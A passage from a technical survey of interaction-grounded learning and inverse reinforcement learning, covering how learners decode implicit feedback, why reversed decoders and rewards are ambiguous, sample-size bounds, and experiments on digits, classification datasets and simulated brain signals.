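The paper gives the warm-up as 2K²/η² rounds in Theorem 2 but as 2K²ι/η² in Lemma 5. Only the second agrees with the requirement that ε be at most η/2. Without ι, the warm-up would be the same length for a choice among ten pairs as for a choice among ten billion. With ten actions and a margin of 0.8, the first formula gives 313 rounds and the second about 9,100. If the learner's best policy is always right, acting at random during the longer warm-up yields about 8,200 fewer successes than following that policy.

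Later methods for feedback that varies with the context also begin with random exploration. The first such method with a proof, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, has regret of the same order, T^(2/3). The extension to several steps, by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, has regret of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds would be 10,000 for the first method and about 32,000 for the second. The multi-step learner has to find policies that reach each final state before it can collect feedback there. It ignores states that it can hardly ever reach, because they would supply too little data and contribute little to the regret.

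In the 2024 method, a quantity σ serves as a margin. It is half the distance between the probability required to count a round as a success and the highest probability that a failure could produce. Estimation error makes a sharp cut-off risky. For the three buttons with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, successes with the first button only just reach the cut-off of 0.6, so an estimate of 0.59 would misclassify all of them as failures. Zhang and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a ramp of width σ. Here σ is 0.05, so the assigned reward rises from 0 at a probability of 0.55 to 1 at 0.6, and an estimate of 0.59 still gets a reward of 0.8.

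### Knowing when to stop

A fixed warm-up requires the learner to know η in advance. Xie and colleagues also give a test that uses the data instead, which lets the learner start exploiting once the highest estimated score exceeds V(π_bad) + ε.

A mirrored pair's true score is at most V(π_bad), and its estimate is at most ε too high, so a pair that passes the check cannot be mirrored. A learner that checks repeatedly needs an error bound that holds at every check, which makes ι somewhat larger.

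When the margin exists, the test passes by the time ε drops below η/2, and often sooner. In the ten-action problem with clear feedback, V(π_bad) is 0.1 and the intended pair's true score is 0.9. In the worst case, the estimate is ε too low, and the test passes once ε is below 0.4, after about 9,100 rounds. If the estimate is close to 0.9, the test passes once ε is below 0.8, after about 2,300 rounds.

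The test also gives some protection when the identifiability assumption is false. On the machine with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the mirrored pair scores highest, but its true score only equals V(π_bad). As long as the error bound holds, no pair passes, and the learner keeps exploring instead of committing to the button that never works. However, the test can also reject a correct answer forever. With three actions, one of them right, and a largest decoder gap of 0.5, the intended pair is the true optimum, but its score is again exactly V(π_bad). In both cases the learner needs a reliable value for V(π_bad), or at least an upper limit on it. If it underestimates how often random choice succeeds, a mirrored pair may pass.

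### Why the bounds ask for too much

The theorem overestimates how many presses are needed in the three-button example. Three fixed choices of button and four ways to read the two sounds give the learner twelve pairs, and the margin is 1/3. For a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives about 1,630 presses. The exact scores show that 300 presses are enough to bring the probability of a reversal below 0.1 per cent.

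One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the contributions. A contribution near K − 1 can be large, but it occurs in only about one round in K, so the variance is at most K − 1. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. Langford and Zhang use it to get a requirement that grows roughly in proportion to K, whereas E2G's warm-up grows with K². In the ten-action problem with ι = 29, Bernstein's inequality lowers the 580,000 rounds to about 213,000 and the 9,100 to about 3,700. The saving increases with the number of actions.

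The bound also has to hold for all pairs at once, so it adds up the chances of error as though each pair could go wrong separately, even though many policies and decoders in a large collection behave almost identically. Counting pairs gives absurdly large data requirements for models with many parameters. A linear classifier for the ten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels has 7,850 parameters. If each is stored in 32 bits, ι is about 174,000 for the policy alone, and the warm-up at a margin of 0.8 would take about 54 million rounds.

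Better measures of complexity reduce such figures but don't solve the problem for neural networks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for their method can be prohibitively large for deep networks, and note that ordinary supervised learning theory has the same difficulty. They still got satisfactory results, and suggest that this is partly due to gradient-based training, which their bound doesn't account for.

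The dependence on 1/η² is harder to remove. Random error in an average shrinks as 1/√n, so when sampling noise obscures the difference between two scores, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many rounds. Sharper inequalities can reduce the constants and weaken the dependence on K, but a problem with a tiny margin still needs a lot of data.

### The digit experiment

In 2021, Xie and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The learner saw an image and guessed the digit. It then received another image as feedback, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told it the correct digit or what the feedback images meant.

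The experiment used 60,000 examples and averaged the results over 16 runs. A classifier trained on the correct labels reached an accuracy of 90.62 per cent. A bandit learner that observed the true reward for its own guesses reached 85.58 per cent, and the learner that had to decode the reward reached 82.21 per cent. Accuracy fell by about 5 points when the learner saw the result of only one guess per image, and by about 3 more when it also had to work out what the feedback meant. Hu and colleagues report a spread of 4.3 points around the 82.21 per cent average. A mirrored policy would almost never name the right digit, so even one among the 16 runs would have pushed the spread above 20 points. Xie and colleagues had added restarts and a correction for reversed decoders, so the absence of mirrored runs is not evidence that training avoids the mirrored solution unaided.

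The online version used 4,000 exploration events, fewer than half the 9,100 rounds that the formula gives even for ι = 29. For a linear classifier, the formula would give millions of rounds.

This was a proof of concept under favourable conditions. The task had ten actions and one right answer, which allows a large margin, and the feedback depended only on the reward. Hu and colleagues repeated the task with 60,000 samples but replaced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the feedback images with other symbols. Their method did about as well as E2G on clean feedback, at 81.6 per cent, and clearly better at every level of noise.

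One kind of noise in their tests replaced the digit with a "t" after a correct guess and an "f" after a wrong one. When these letters replaced 10 per cent of the digits, the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' method fell to 71 per cent, and E2G did worse. The margin need not have shrunk, because the feedback still depended only on the reward and a flexible enough decoder could still have read every image correctly. Accuracy probably fell because the decoder had to learn more symbols from the same number of samples, with few examples of the letters.

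In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the feedback for a correct guess was the digit after the true one, and the feedback for a wrong guess was the digit before it. A 7 could therefore mean a correct guess when the true digit was 6 or a wrong guess when it was 8. After 60,000 rounds, a learner that explored first and then kept one fixed policy reached a test accuracy of 75.9 per cent, while one that kept learning as it favoured promising actions reached 90.3 per cent. The second learner's accuracy was 90.3 per cent with the ramp and 89.4 per cent with the sharp cut-off, a difference that could be chance given four runs and a standard deviation of about 4 points.

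The researchers also tried a text task, in which the learner chose among five answers to a question and received a written reaction from a simulated user. A language model with 8 billion parameters learned to interpret the reactions from 10,000 randomly chosen answers, far fewer than any bound based on counting its possible parameter values would require. The method's settings also did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The researchers allowed the five expected rewards to add up to as much as 2.5, but the theorem requires a limit strictly below 2.5. Its formula for σ would have given zero, so they set σ to 0.1 by hand. The learner still improved from the text alone. Only one of the five answers was good, so the data had a much wider margin than those settings assumed.

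## Feedback that reveals the action: an exact symmetry and how to break it

The original objective J splits into a product only if the feedback depends on the reward alone. Many real reactions also depend on what the learner just did. In 2022, Xie and colleagues gave the example of an implant in the parietal cortex, a brain region that processes numbers. A person imagines a number and a program displays its guess. The recorded signal then mixes the person's response to seeing the displayed number with their judgement of whether it matches the imagined one.

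Xie and colleagues designed a new objective for this kind of feedback. It solves the mixed-signal problem but gives the intended solution and the mirrored one exactly the same score, so the learner needs a separate step to choose between them.

### Where the original objective goes wrong

Suppose the contexts and the actions are both the numbers 1 to 10. The learner sees a number and earns a reward of 1 for naming it and 0 for naming any other. The feedback equals the action after a failure and the action plus one after a success, with 1 following 10. Someone who knew this rule could determine the reward by comparing the feedback with the action.

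The 2021 decoder reads only the feedback. Each of the ten numbers comes back equally often under both random guessing and the best policy, which always names the right number. Every such decoder therefore has the same average under both policies, and J gives the best policy a score of 0.

A policy that always names 1 gets feedback of 1 in nine of the ten contexts and 2 in the other. A decoder that counts a 1 as success averages 0.9 under this policy and 0.1 under random guessing, so the pair scores 0.8. (The paper gives 0.9 for a decoder that recognises 2, but that figure counts a success in every context. By the paper's definitions, that decoder scores 0.) A short calculation shows that no pair scores above 0.8 and that the policies reaching it are right at most 20 per cent of the time, so a learner that optimised J perfectly would end up with one of these policies.

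Letting the decoder read the action as well doesn't solve the problem. The intended pair then scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but so does a decoder that outputs 1 whenever the action is 1, paired with the policy that always names 1. J compares policies that take different actions, so a decoder can raise J by responding to the action instead of the reward. Xie and colleagues avoid this by comparing only rounds in which the learner took the same action.

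### Fitting one action at a time

For each action, the learner fits a predictor f, which estimates the hidden reward from the context, and a decoder ψ, which estimates it from the feedback. In a real round the two estimates should agree, because they concern the same reward. Training for agreement alone is not enough, since both models could always output 0. The learner therefore also pairs the context of one round with the feedback of another round that had the same action, and trains the models to disagree on these shuffled pairs. Contrasting real pairs with artificial ones is called contrastive learning.

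The loss for one action, which the learner minimises, is

L = E[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] − E[(f(x̃) − ψ(ỹ))²],

where x̃ and ỹ come from the shuffled pairs. Shuffling changes which context goes with which feedback but leaves the contexts and the feedback themselves unchanged. The squared terms therefore cancel, leaving

L = −2·(E[f(x)·ψ(y)] − E[f(x)]·E[ψ(y)]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of the two guesses, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together.

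The next step needs an assumption: given the action and the reward, the feedback does not depend on the context. This is weaker than the 2021 assumption, which also excluded the action. Write ρ for the average reward of the action in the data. Let f₁ and f₀ be the predictor's average outputs in rounds with a reward of 1 and 0, and define ψ₁ and ψ₀ likewise for the decoder. Then

E[f(x)·ψ(y)] = ρ·f₁ψ₁ + (1 − ρ)·f₀ψ₀,

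E[f(x)] = ρ·f₁ + (1 − ρ)·f₀,

E[ψ(y)] = ρ·ψ₁ + (1 − ρ)·ψ₀.

Multiplying the last two lines, subtracting the result from the first and collecting terms gives

L = −2ρ(1 − ρ)·(f₁ − f₀)·(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The last factor is the decoder gap for this action. The loss is lowest when both differences are as large as possible and have the same sign. Replacing f by 1 − f and ψ by 1 − ψ flips both signs and leaves the loss unchanged. So ψ and 1 − ψ reach the same score, provided the class of predictors contains 1 − f whenever it contains f, as linear models and neural networks normally do. The intended and mirrored peaks therefore have equal height whatever the baseline, whereas under J the baseline could make the intended peak higher.

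In the number-naming example, the intended models for action 1 output 1 for context 1 and for feedback 2. They agree in every real round and disagree in 18 per cent of shuffled pairs, so the loss is −0.18. The two reversed models agree and disagree on the same pairs, so their loss is also −0.18.

The formula also shows when the method has nothing to learn from. If an action always succeeds or always fails, ρ(1 − ρ) is zero. If it succeeds equally often in every context, no predictor can separate its successes from its failures, so f₁ − f₀ is zero. The method therefore can't handle the machine with two buttons, which has no context.

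### Two worlds that produce the same data

A better loss function would not remove the tie, because the earlier argument about a reversed environment still applies when the feedback also depends on the action. In the reversed environment, every expected reward R(x, a) becomes 1 − R(x, a), and the feedback that used to follow a success now follows a failure, and vice versa. In the original environment, the probability of seeing feedback y is

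P(y | x, a) = R(x, a)·P(y | a, r = 1) + (1 − R(x, a))·P(y | a, r = 0).

In the reversed one, the two terms on the right swap places and their sum stays the same. (The example that Xie and colleagues print keeps the feedback distributions identical in the two environments, which would make the data differ. The argument needs them exchanged.)

Every policy therefore produces the same contexts, actions and feedback in both worlds, so neither more data nor cleverer exploration can separate them.

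Feedback that depends on the action makes the ambiguity worse, because the same exchange works for any subset of the actions. With K actions, 2ᴷ worlds produce identical data, or 1,024 for ten actions. If the learner in the number-naming task decodes nine actions correctly but reverses the decoder for action 1, naming 1 looks as good as naming the right number in the nine other contexts. In context 1, every action looks like a failure. If the learner breaks these ties at random, this one error reduces its accuracy from 100 to 46 per cent.

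### A baseline on a known side of one half

To choose between the worlds, Xie and colleagues assume that the learner has some outside knowledge about each action. There must be a baseline policy that takes the action reasonably often, in at least a share c of rounds. The baseline's average reward in the rounds where it takes that action, ρ_b, must lie at least η_b away from one half:

|ρ_b − ½| ≥ η_b, with η_b > 0.

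This η_b is the baseline margin. The learner must also know whether the average is above or below one half. A policy whose score on an action is always 0 or always 1 has the largest possible margin, but it is useless as an anchor unless the learner knows which.

The baseline for all the actions is often random choice. The condition then means that no single action is right in more than ½ − η_b of all contexts. In digit classification, each label is right about a tenth of the time, so η_b is about 0.4.

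The full algorithm runs as follows.

1. The learner collects rounds of context, action and feedback while choosing actions at random.
2. For each action, it fits a predictor and a decoder by minimising the contrastive loss on the rounds with that action.
3. It computes the decoder's average output under the baseline. With a good decoder, this comes out close to either ρ_b or 1 − ρ_b.
4. If the baseline should lie below one half but the average lies above it, the learner replaces ψ by 1 − ψ.
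5. It fills in the decoded reward for every recorded round and passes the record to an ordinary contextual bandit method, which finds a policy.

For the digits, the average in step 3 is about 0.1 for a correct decoder and 0.9 for a reversed one, so the two are easy to tell apart.

The check does harm when the assumption is false. Suppose one label is right in 60 per cent of contexts, but the learner assumes every label is right less than half the time. A perfectly fitted decoder for that label averages 0.6, so step 4 reverses it. More data makes this error more certain. A designer who knew about the common label could set the expected average above one half.

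Noisy feedback can cause the same error. The theory assumes that some decoder recovers the reward perfectly for each action, which is a stronger assumption than in 2021. A user might hum 90 per cent of the time when she is pleased and 50 per cent when she isn't. If an action pleases her in a tenth of rounds, she hums in 54 per cent of them. The decoder that correctly reads a hum as approval therefore averages above one half, and step 4 reverses it even though the baseline does very badly.

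### How much data the sign needs

According to the theorem of Xie and colleagues, the learner gets every direction right with high probability once the number of random rounds reaches the order of

K³·d / (min{η_b·Δ_f, K·c})².

Here d grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors and decoders available, and Δ_f is how far the best predictor can separate an action's successes from its failures. When the baseline is random choice, c is 1/K and the denominator becomes (η_b·Δ_f)².

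The factor K³ has two sources. Each action occurs in only one round in K, which contributes a factor of K. The loss also contains ρ(1 − ρ), which is about 1/K if an action is right in one context out of K, so the estimate must be K times as accurate, and this takes K² times as much data.

More actions can also help, because they push each action's average reward further below one half. In a balanced classification task, η_b equals ½ − 1/K, which is 1/6 with three classes and 0.4 with ten. With two classes it is zero, and no amount of data is enough. If d and Δ_f stay the same, going from three to ten classes multiplies K³ by 37 but the whole expression by only about 6.

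As in the 2021 theorem, the margin affects only how long the learner must wait before it can rely on the signs. After that, the policy's regret is the sum of a term that falls as 1/√n and the regret of the bandit method in step 5.

### Results on classification data and simulated brain signals

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 271 classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection. Each dataset had at least three classes, with no class covering more than half of the examples, so random choice qualified as a baseline. The learner guessed a label and received two numbers, its own guess and the hidden reward, but was not told what either meant. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the feedback was an image of a different digit, three above the guess if the guess was correct and three below if it was wrong, counting modulo 10. The table gives the percentage of correct labels,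 averaged over 20 trials.

| Task | Best single label | 2021 method | Per-action method | Learner with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 datasets | 25.28 | 15.65 | 35.74 | 57.98 |
| The 83 larger datasets | 22.57 | 11.91 | 50.11 | 58.41 |
| Digits, feedback reveals the guess | not given | 9.18 | 83.63 | 87.64 |
| Digits, feedback shows only the reward | not given | 86.13 | 86.14 | 87.64 |

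The 2021 method did worse than always giving the most common label. The per-action method did much better, and on the digits it lost nothing when the feedback left out the guess. But across all the datasets it stayed 22 points behind the learner that was given the reward, even though the reward was one of the two numbers available to it.

Much of that gap seems to come from a lack of data. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the gap shrinks to about 8 points. The same pattern appears in two of the datasets with 26 classes. On the one with 20,000 examples, the method reached 11 per cent accuracy, against 54 per cent with the true reward. On the one with a million examples, it reached 33 per cent, against 42.

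Some of the failures on small datasets look like reversals. On a dataset with 625 examples and three classes, the learner with the true reward scored 86 per cent, while the per-action method scored 25 per cent, below the roughly 33 per cent expected from guessing. The reported standard error of 6.6 points over 20 trials implies a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs. A mixture of correct and reversed runs would produce such a spread, although the paper doesn't report individual runs.

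The brain-signal test simulated the number-guessing task with software that draws on real scans. The imagined number was 7, 8 or 9. The context was the simulated brain activity during imagination, and the feedback was a weighted average of the simulated responses to seeing the guess and judging it. Over 666 trials, the per-action method was 89.10 per cent accurate with 1 per cent noise, 76.60 with 5 per cent and 64.25 with 10 per cent. The 2021 method scored between 32.60 and 33.75 per cent, about what random guessing among three numbers would give. No person used the interface, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a user who gets tired or changes how she reacts.

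### The same tie with mutual information

The mutual-information objective of Hu and colleagues has the same tie between a decoder and its reversal. Writing R_ψ for the decoded reward, they minimise

I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β·I(X, A; R_ψ).

The first term is zero if the decoded reward explains all the dependence between the feedback and the context-action pair. Hu and colleagues added the second term, with a weight β that the designer chooses, because a decoder fitted with the first term alone can overfit noise in the feedback.

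On the ten-button machine with one working button, the correct decoder leaves nothing unexplained and its decoded reward shares 0.47 bits with the action, so its score is −0.47β. The reversed decoder gets the same score, while a decoder with a constant output gets +0.47. The objective therefore rules out the constant decoder but can't distinguish the correct decoder from the reversed one.

Neither term is easy to compute when the feedback is an image, so Hu and colleagues train two auxiliary models to estimate them. They adjust the decoder against those estimates, which makes the training a min-max problem. They then train the policy with an ordinary bandit method. Their sample bound limits how far the learned decoder's score can be from the best possible score. A reversed decoder can meet such a bound perfectly, so the bound does not guarantee that the learned decoder has the right direction.

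### When a sign is not enough

With two reward levels, the learner has to determine one sign, or one per user in the personalised setting of Maghakian and colleagues, where each user reacts in her own way. They tested their method in a simulation with 100 users and 100 words. Half the words meant approval and half disapproval, but half of the users reversed the convention. The method cleanly split the words into two groups and the users into two groups. The assumption that success is rare for each user determined each user's sign.

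The recommender also needed a third reward level, for dissatisfaction, which adds to the ambiguity. The values 1, 0 and −1 can be assigned to the three kinds of reaction in six ways, and the data are equally likely under all of them. The assumption that people ignore most items identifies the reactions worth 0. The hand-specified function for negative signals separates the other two kinds, provided it never flags a satisfied user and flags a dissatisfied one at least some of the time.

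The learner gives each flagged reaction a reward of −1/α, where α is the share of dislikes that the function catches, and gives other rare reactions a reward of 1. If the function catches a quarter of dislikes, a flagged reaction gets −4. An item that people always dislike then averages ¼·(−4) + ¾·1 = −0.25, so its score is correctly negative even though three quarters of the dislikes go unflagged.

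The production data show the benefit of the third level. Compared with a recommender that used a hand-built reward, the two-level version increased dislikes by about 34 per cent and reduced likes by about 5 per cent. The three-level version showed no clear difference from the hand-built reward on any measure, even though it had no access to that reward.

Zhang and colleagues' 2024 proofs cover personalised feedback only when the hidden reward is 0 or 1. Their margin σ, like η_b, shrinks to zero as the share of right answers approaches one half. With ten possible labels, σ is 0.44 if one label is right and 0.04 if four are. Their regret bound scales as σ^(−2/3), so it is almost five times as large with four right labels as with one.

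The multi-step extension by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 also keeps the reward binary. It requires the condition on rare success to hold in every context and every final state where the actions differ in value. They report that it learned personalised goals on both a synthetic task and booking data from real users. They also describe a 2025 paper by Xu and others on natural-language feedback, whose guarantees assume a reliable oracle for verifying the signal. This is a strong assumption, and it again relies on outside knowledge.

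### Interfaces that calibrate themselves

Engineers of brain-computer interfaces encountered this problem before the term "interaction-grounded learning" existed. Grizou lists work from as early as 2011 on learning a task and the meaning of a user's feedback at the same time. These systems break the symmetry by assuming that the user's intended task belongs to a restricted set.

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) starts from a set of possible tasks, such as reaching one of several places in a virtual world. The program chooses the task and the interpretation of the brain signals that together best explain the interaction so far. It also measures its uncertainty about both and moves the agent towards places where the remaining hypotheses make different predictions. Four users steered an agent to a target this way with no calibration beforehand.

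In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested a similar approach with eight users who directed a device across a grid. The feedback was the brain's response to a perceived mistake. The users had workable control from the start, and comparisons with earlier results gave some evidence that performance was similar to that of interfaces with standard calibration.

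As with the vault, restricting the tasks breaks the symmetry only if no two tasks are mirror images. For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, and the user's target is at either the left end or the right end. Every step towards one end is a step away from the other. Every possible walk therefore fits both the hypothesis that the target is on the left and a certain signal means approval, and the hypothesis that the target is on the right and the same signal means disapproval.

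If the two possible targets are moved inwards, to the second and fourth squares, a step from the fifth square to the fourth brings the agent closer to both, so the user's response must be approval whichever target she has in mind. The agent can go to the fifth square, take that step to learn what approval looks like, and then use this to interpret her response to a step between the two targets.

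## What expert demonstrations determine, and what they leave open

Learning from expert demonstrations is still a joint problem, even though the demonstrations contain no signals to decode, because every candidate reward comes with the policy that is best under it. With unlimited data, the learner recovers the expert's policy exactly and can rule out the reversed reward. But infinitely many other rewards fit the demonstrations as well as the true one does, and some of them lead to bad behaviour when the environment changes.

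### The joint problem in two forms

People don't choose the same action every time, so the theory must account for this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes an expert who maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of her policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the actions. The expert nearly always takes the best action when λ is near 0 and chooses almost at random when λ is very large.

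Let v(s) be the most that such an expert can expect from state s onwards, counting both reward and entropy bonus. The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)].

The best policy then gives each action the probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ).

With λ = 1, an action worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more than another is four times as likely.

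Each reward R leads to exactly one such policy, π_R. The learner looks for the reward whose policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely, so it maximises the average log-likelihood

L(R) = E_expert[ln π_R(a|s)].

Kang traces this arrangement to the economist John Rust, who in 1987 proposed an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that solves for the policy.

The same problem can take the form of a contest. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives

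λ ln π_R(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s).

Add this up along the expert's path, weighting step t by γᵗ. The term γE[v(s′)] from each step cancels the −v(s) of the next one, so only the first −v(s₀) is left:

λ·E_expert[Σ γᵗ ln π_R(aₜ|sₜ)] = E_expert[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[v(s₀)].

The left-hand side is the log-likelihood with more weight on early steps. On the right, v(s₀) is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can reach. Reward learning therefore widens the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's total of reward and entropy bonus, and policy training narrows it. Both stop when the learner's policy matches the expert's. With unlimited data, the extra weight on early steps doesn't change this outcome, because the weighted and unweighted likelihoods are both highest when the two policies match.

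### One policy, many rewards

If the learner's policy differs from the expert's in any state that she visits, the average log-likelihood is below its maximum. The demonstrations therefore determine the policy in all those states. They don't determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if a policy π gives every action some probability, then for any function v of the state there is exactly one reward that has π as its best policy and v as its values:

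R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the earlier equation rearranged, so every reward that fits must have this form. The harder part of the proof shows that any choice of v gives a reward that fits. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar established the corresponding result for their own models in 2002.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state.

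Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and two buttons, "stay" and "move". Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. In each room, an expert presses the button that leads to B with probability 0.8, which is "move" in A and "stay" in B. Setting v(A) = 0 fixes an overall constant and leaves v(B) free. Three choices of v(B) give three quite different rewards.

| Reward | v(B) | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
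|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button reward | 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Room reward | 2.77 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Toll reward | 4 | −1.61 | −2.22 | 1.78 | 2.39 |

Under the button reward, the expert likes pressing the buttons that lead to B and doesn't care which room she is in. Under the room reward, B gives her 2.77 more reward than A, whatever she presses. Under the toll reward, B gives her 4 more than A, but each press that leads to B gives her 0.61 less than the alternative.

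The toll reward looks the least plausible, so we check it here. In A, "stay" is worth −1.61 + 0.5·0 = −1.61 and "move" is worth −2.22 + 0.5·4 = −0.22. The exponentials of these values are 0.2 and 0.8, which are the expert's probabilities. They add up to 1, so v(A) = ln 1 = 0, as assumed. In B, "stay" is worth 1.78 + 0.5·4 = 3.78 and "move" is worth 2.39. The difference is again ln 4, so the expert stays with probability 0.8. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is 4, which matches the assumed v(B).

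Any two rewards in the family differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w of the state. This kind of change is called potential shaping, and it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Along any path, the discounted changes are w(s₀) − γw(s₁), then γw(s₁) − γ²w(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except w(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it has already started there.

A method can also pick one member of the family through an unstated assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert is myopic. In the two rooms, such a method would return the button reward, which attributes the expert's whole preference for B to a liking for certain buttons.

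### A perfectly consistent expert reveals less

If the expert picks the better option 80 per cent of the time, the learner can infer from her lapses how much better it is, at least relative to λ. But the learner can't infer this if she always picks the better option, as the user who pressed left a hundred times did.

In the two rooms, suppose the expert always heads for B and the learner considers only rewards that depend on the room. The reward for B could exceed the reward for A by 0.01 or by a million. If the learner assumes only that the expert's actions are optimal, the two rewards could also be equal, because every action is optimal under a constant reward. Ng and Russell described this difficulty in 2000 for perfectly optimal experts. Among the rewards that fit, their method chooses one that makes the expert's policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible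 rule, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that it picks the true reward.

The set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal is the feasible reward set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe it exactly for an expert who takes every optimal action at least sometimes. A reward fits if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

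E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that the expert takes and strict inequality for the others. Ψ is as free as v was before. In addition, each action that the expert avoids can fall short by any positive amount, so the set has many more dimensions than potential shaping alone would give it. Their assumption about the expert does exclude the constant reward if she ever avoids an action, because under a constant reward she would use all of them.

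Whether demonstrations determine the scale of the reward also depends on whether λ is known, because the formula for the family gives R in units of λ. If λ is unknown, doubling both R and λ leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so rescaled rewards fit an inconsistent expert too.

### Why the reversed reward does not fit

Suppose an expert chooses repeatedly between two arms and picks the left one 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the reward difference between the arms must be

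ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

in favour of the left arm. The negated reward has a difference of −ln 4 and predicts that she picks the left arm only 20 per cent of the time. The average log-likelihoods are

0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 for the correct reward,

0.8·ln 0.2 + 0.2·ln 0.8 ≈ −1.33 for the negated one.

Negating the reward lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.83 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per observation, so after ten observations the correct reward typically makes the record about 4,000 times as likely as the negated one does. As the reward difference varies, the likelihood has only one peak, at ln 4, whereas the score J in interaction-grounded learning had a second peak at −ln 4.

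In the earlier setting, a reversed policy could compensate for a reversed decoder. With expert demonstrations, the learner can still reverse its reward and its own policy, but its policy has to match the expert's recorded choices, which stay fixed.

The expert's behavior also rules out the negated reward over many steps, unless the expert shows no preference among actions. The formula for the family is linear in v, so the average of any two rewards that fit also fits. If R and −R both fitted, their average, which is zero everywhere, would fit too. But with zero reward, the expert would collect only the entropy bonus and would choose uniformly at random.

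However, this does not determine the order of immediate rewards within a state. Under the toll reward, the button that the expert prefers has the lower immediate reward in both rooms. Her choices determine the order of the actions' long-run worth, Q, and the toll reward does not change that order.

The argument depends on λ being positive, which means that the expert prefers higher reward. Changing the signs of both λ and v in the formula turns R into −R without changing the policy. The record alone therefore can't rule out an expert who seeks low reward, as was also true of the user who pressed the buttons herself, so the assumption that λ is positive is needed to fix the sign of R.

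### Two experts with the same reward

One expert's behaviour doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. A second expert who has the same reward but cares less about the future can separate the two. In the two rooms, let γ′ be the second expert's discount factor and c the value of v(B) in the table of rewards. Solving for her best policy shows that the logarithm of her odds of heading for B is

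ln 4 − c(0.5 − γ′).

If she has γ′ = 0.25 and heads for B two thirds of the time, her log-odds are ln 2, so c must be 2.77 and the room reward is correct. The next table gives the percentage of choices that lead to B under each reward in this and other situations.

| Situation | Button reward | Room reward | Toll reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rooms, γ = 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Less patient expert, γ = 0.25 | 80 | 67 | 60 |
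| Last choice before a known end | 80 | 50 | 35 |
| The two buttons swap effects, γ = 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 93 |

A second environment can distinguish between rewards, just as a second discount factor can. For example, an expert's choices with the buttons swapped would also show which reward is right. Cao and colleagues show more generally that the behavior of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their situations differ enough. Their condition is hard to check as stated, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run.

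Both experts share one reward, so their two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action:

λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

Since the policies are known, the only unknowns in the linear equations are the values of the n states for each of the two experts, 2n in total. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the equations cannot determine all 2n. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent, meaning that the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. The coefficients depend only on the environments and the discount factors, so a researcher can check this condition before recording any behaviour. The example with two rooms has four unknowns, and two different discount factors give the required three independent equations.

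Rolland and colleagues show that, in a single environment, two discount factors are enough only if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. If both buttons had the same effect in each room, the expert could not influence which room she ended up in, so her choices would not reveal how much she liked B, however patient she was.

For the same reason, some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time independently of the agent's actions and everything else in the environment. Someone may enjoy every activity less when it rains. She can't change the weather, so this dislike doesn't affect her choices, and no observer could detect it from them. The learner in a contextual bandit also can't control the contexts, so demonstrations can show how actions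 compare within a context but not whether one context is better than another.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49, the equations for the two rooms are still independent, but the second expert would head for B 80 per cent of the time under the button reward and 79.6 per cent under the room reward. Telling the two rewards apart would take a very large sample. When the transition probabilities are estimated, tiny errors can also make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the equations to pass the test by a margin that exceeds the estimation error.

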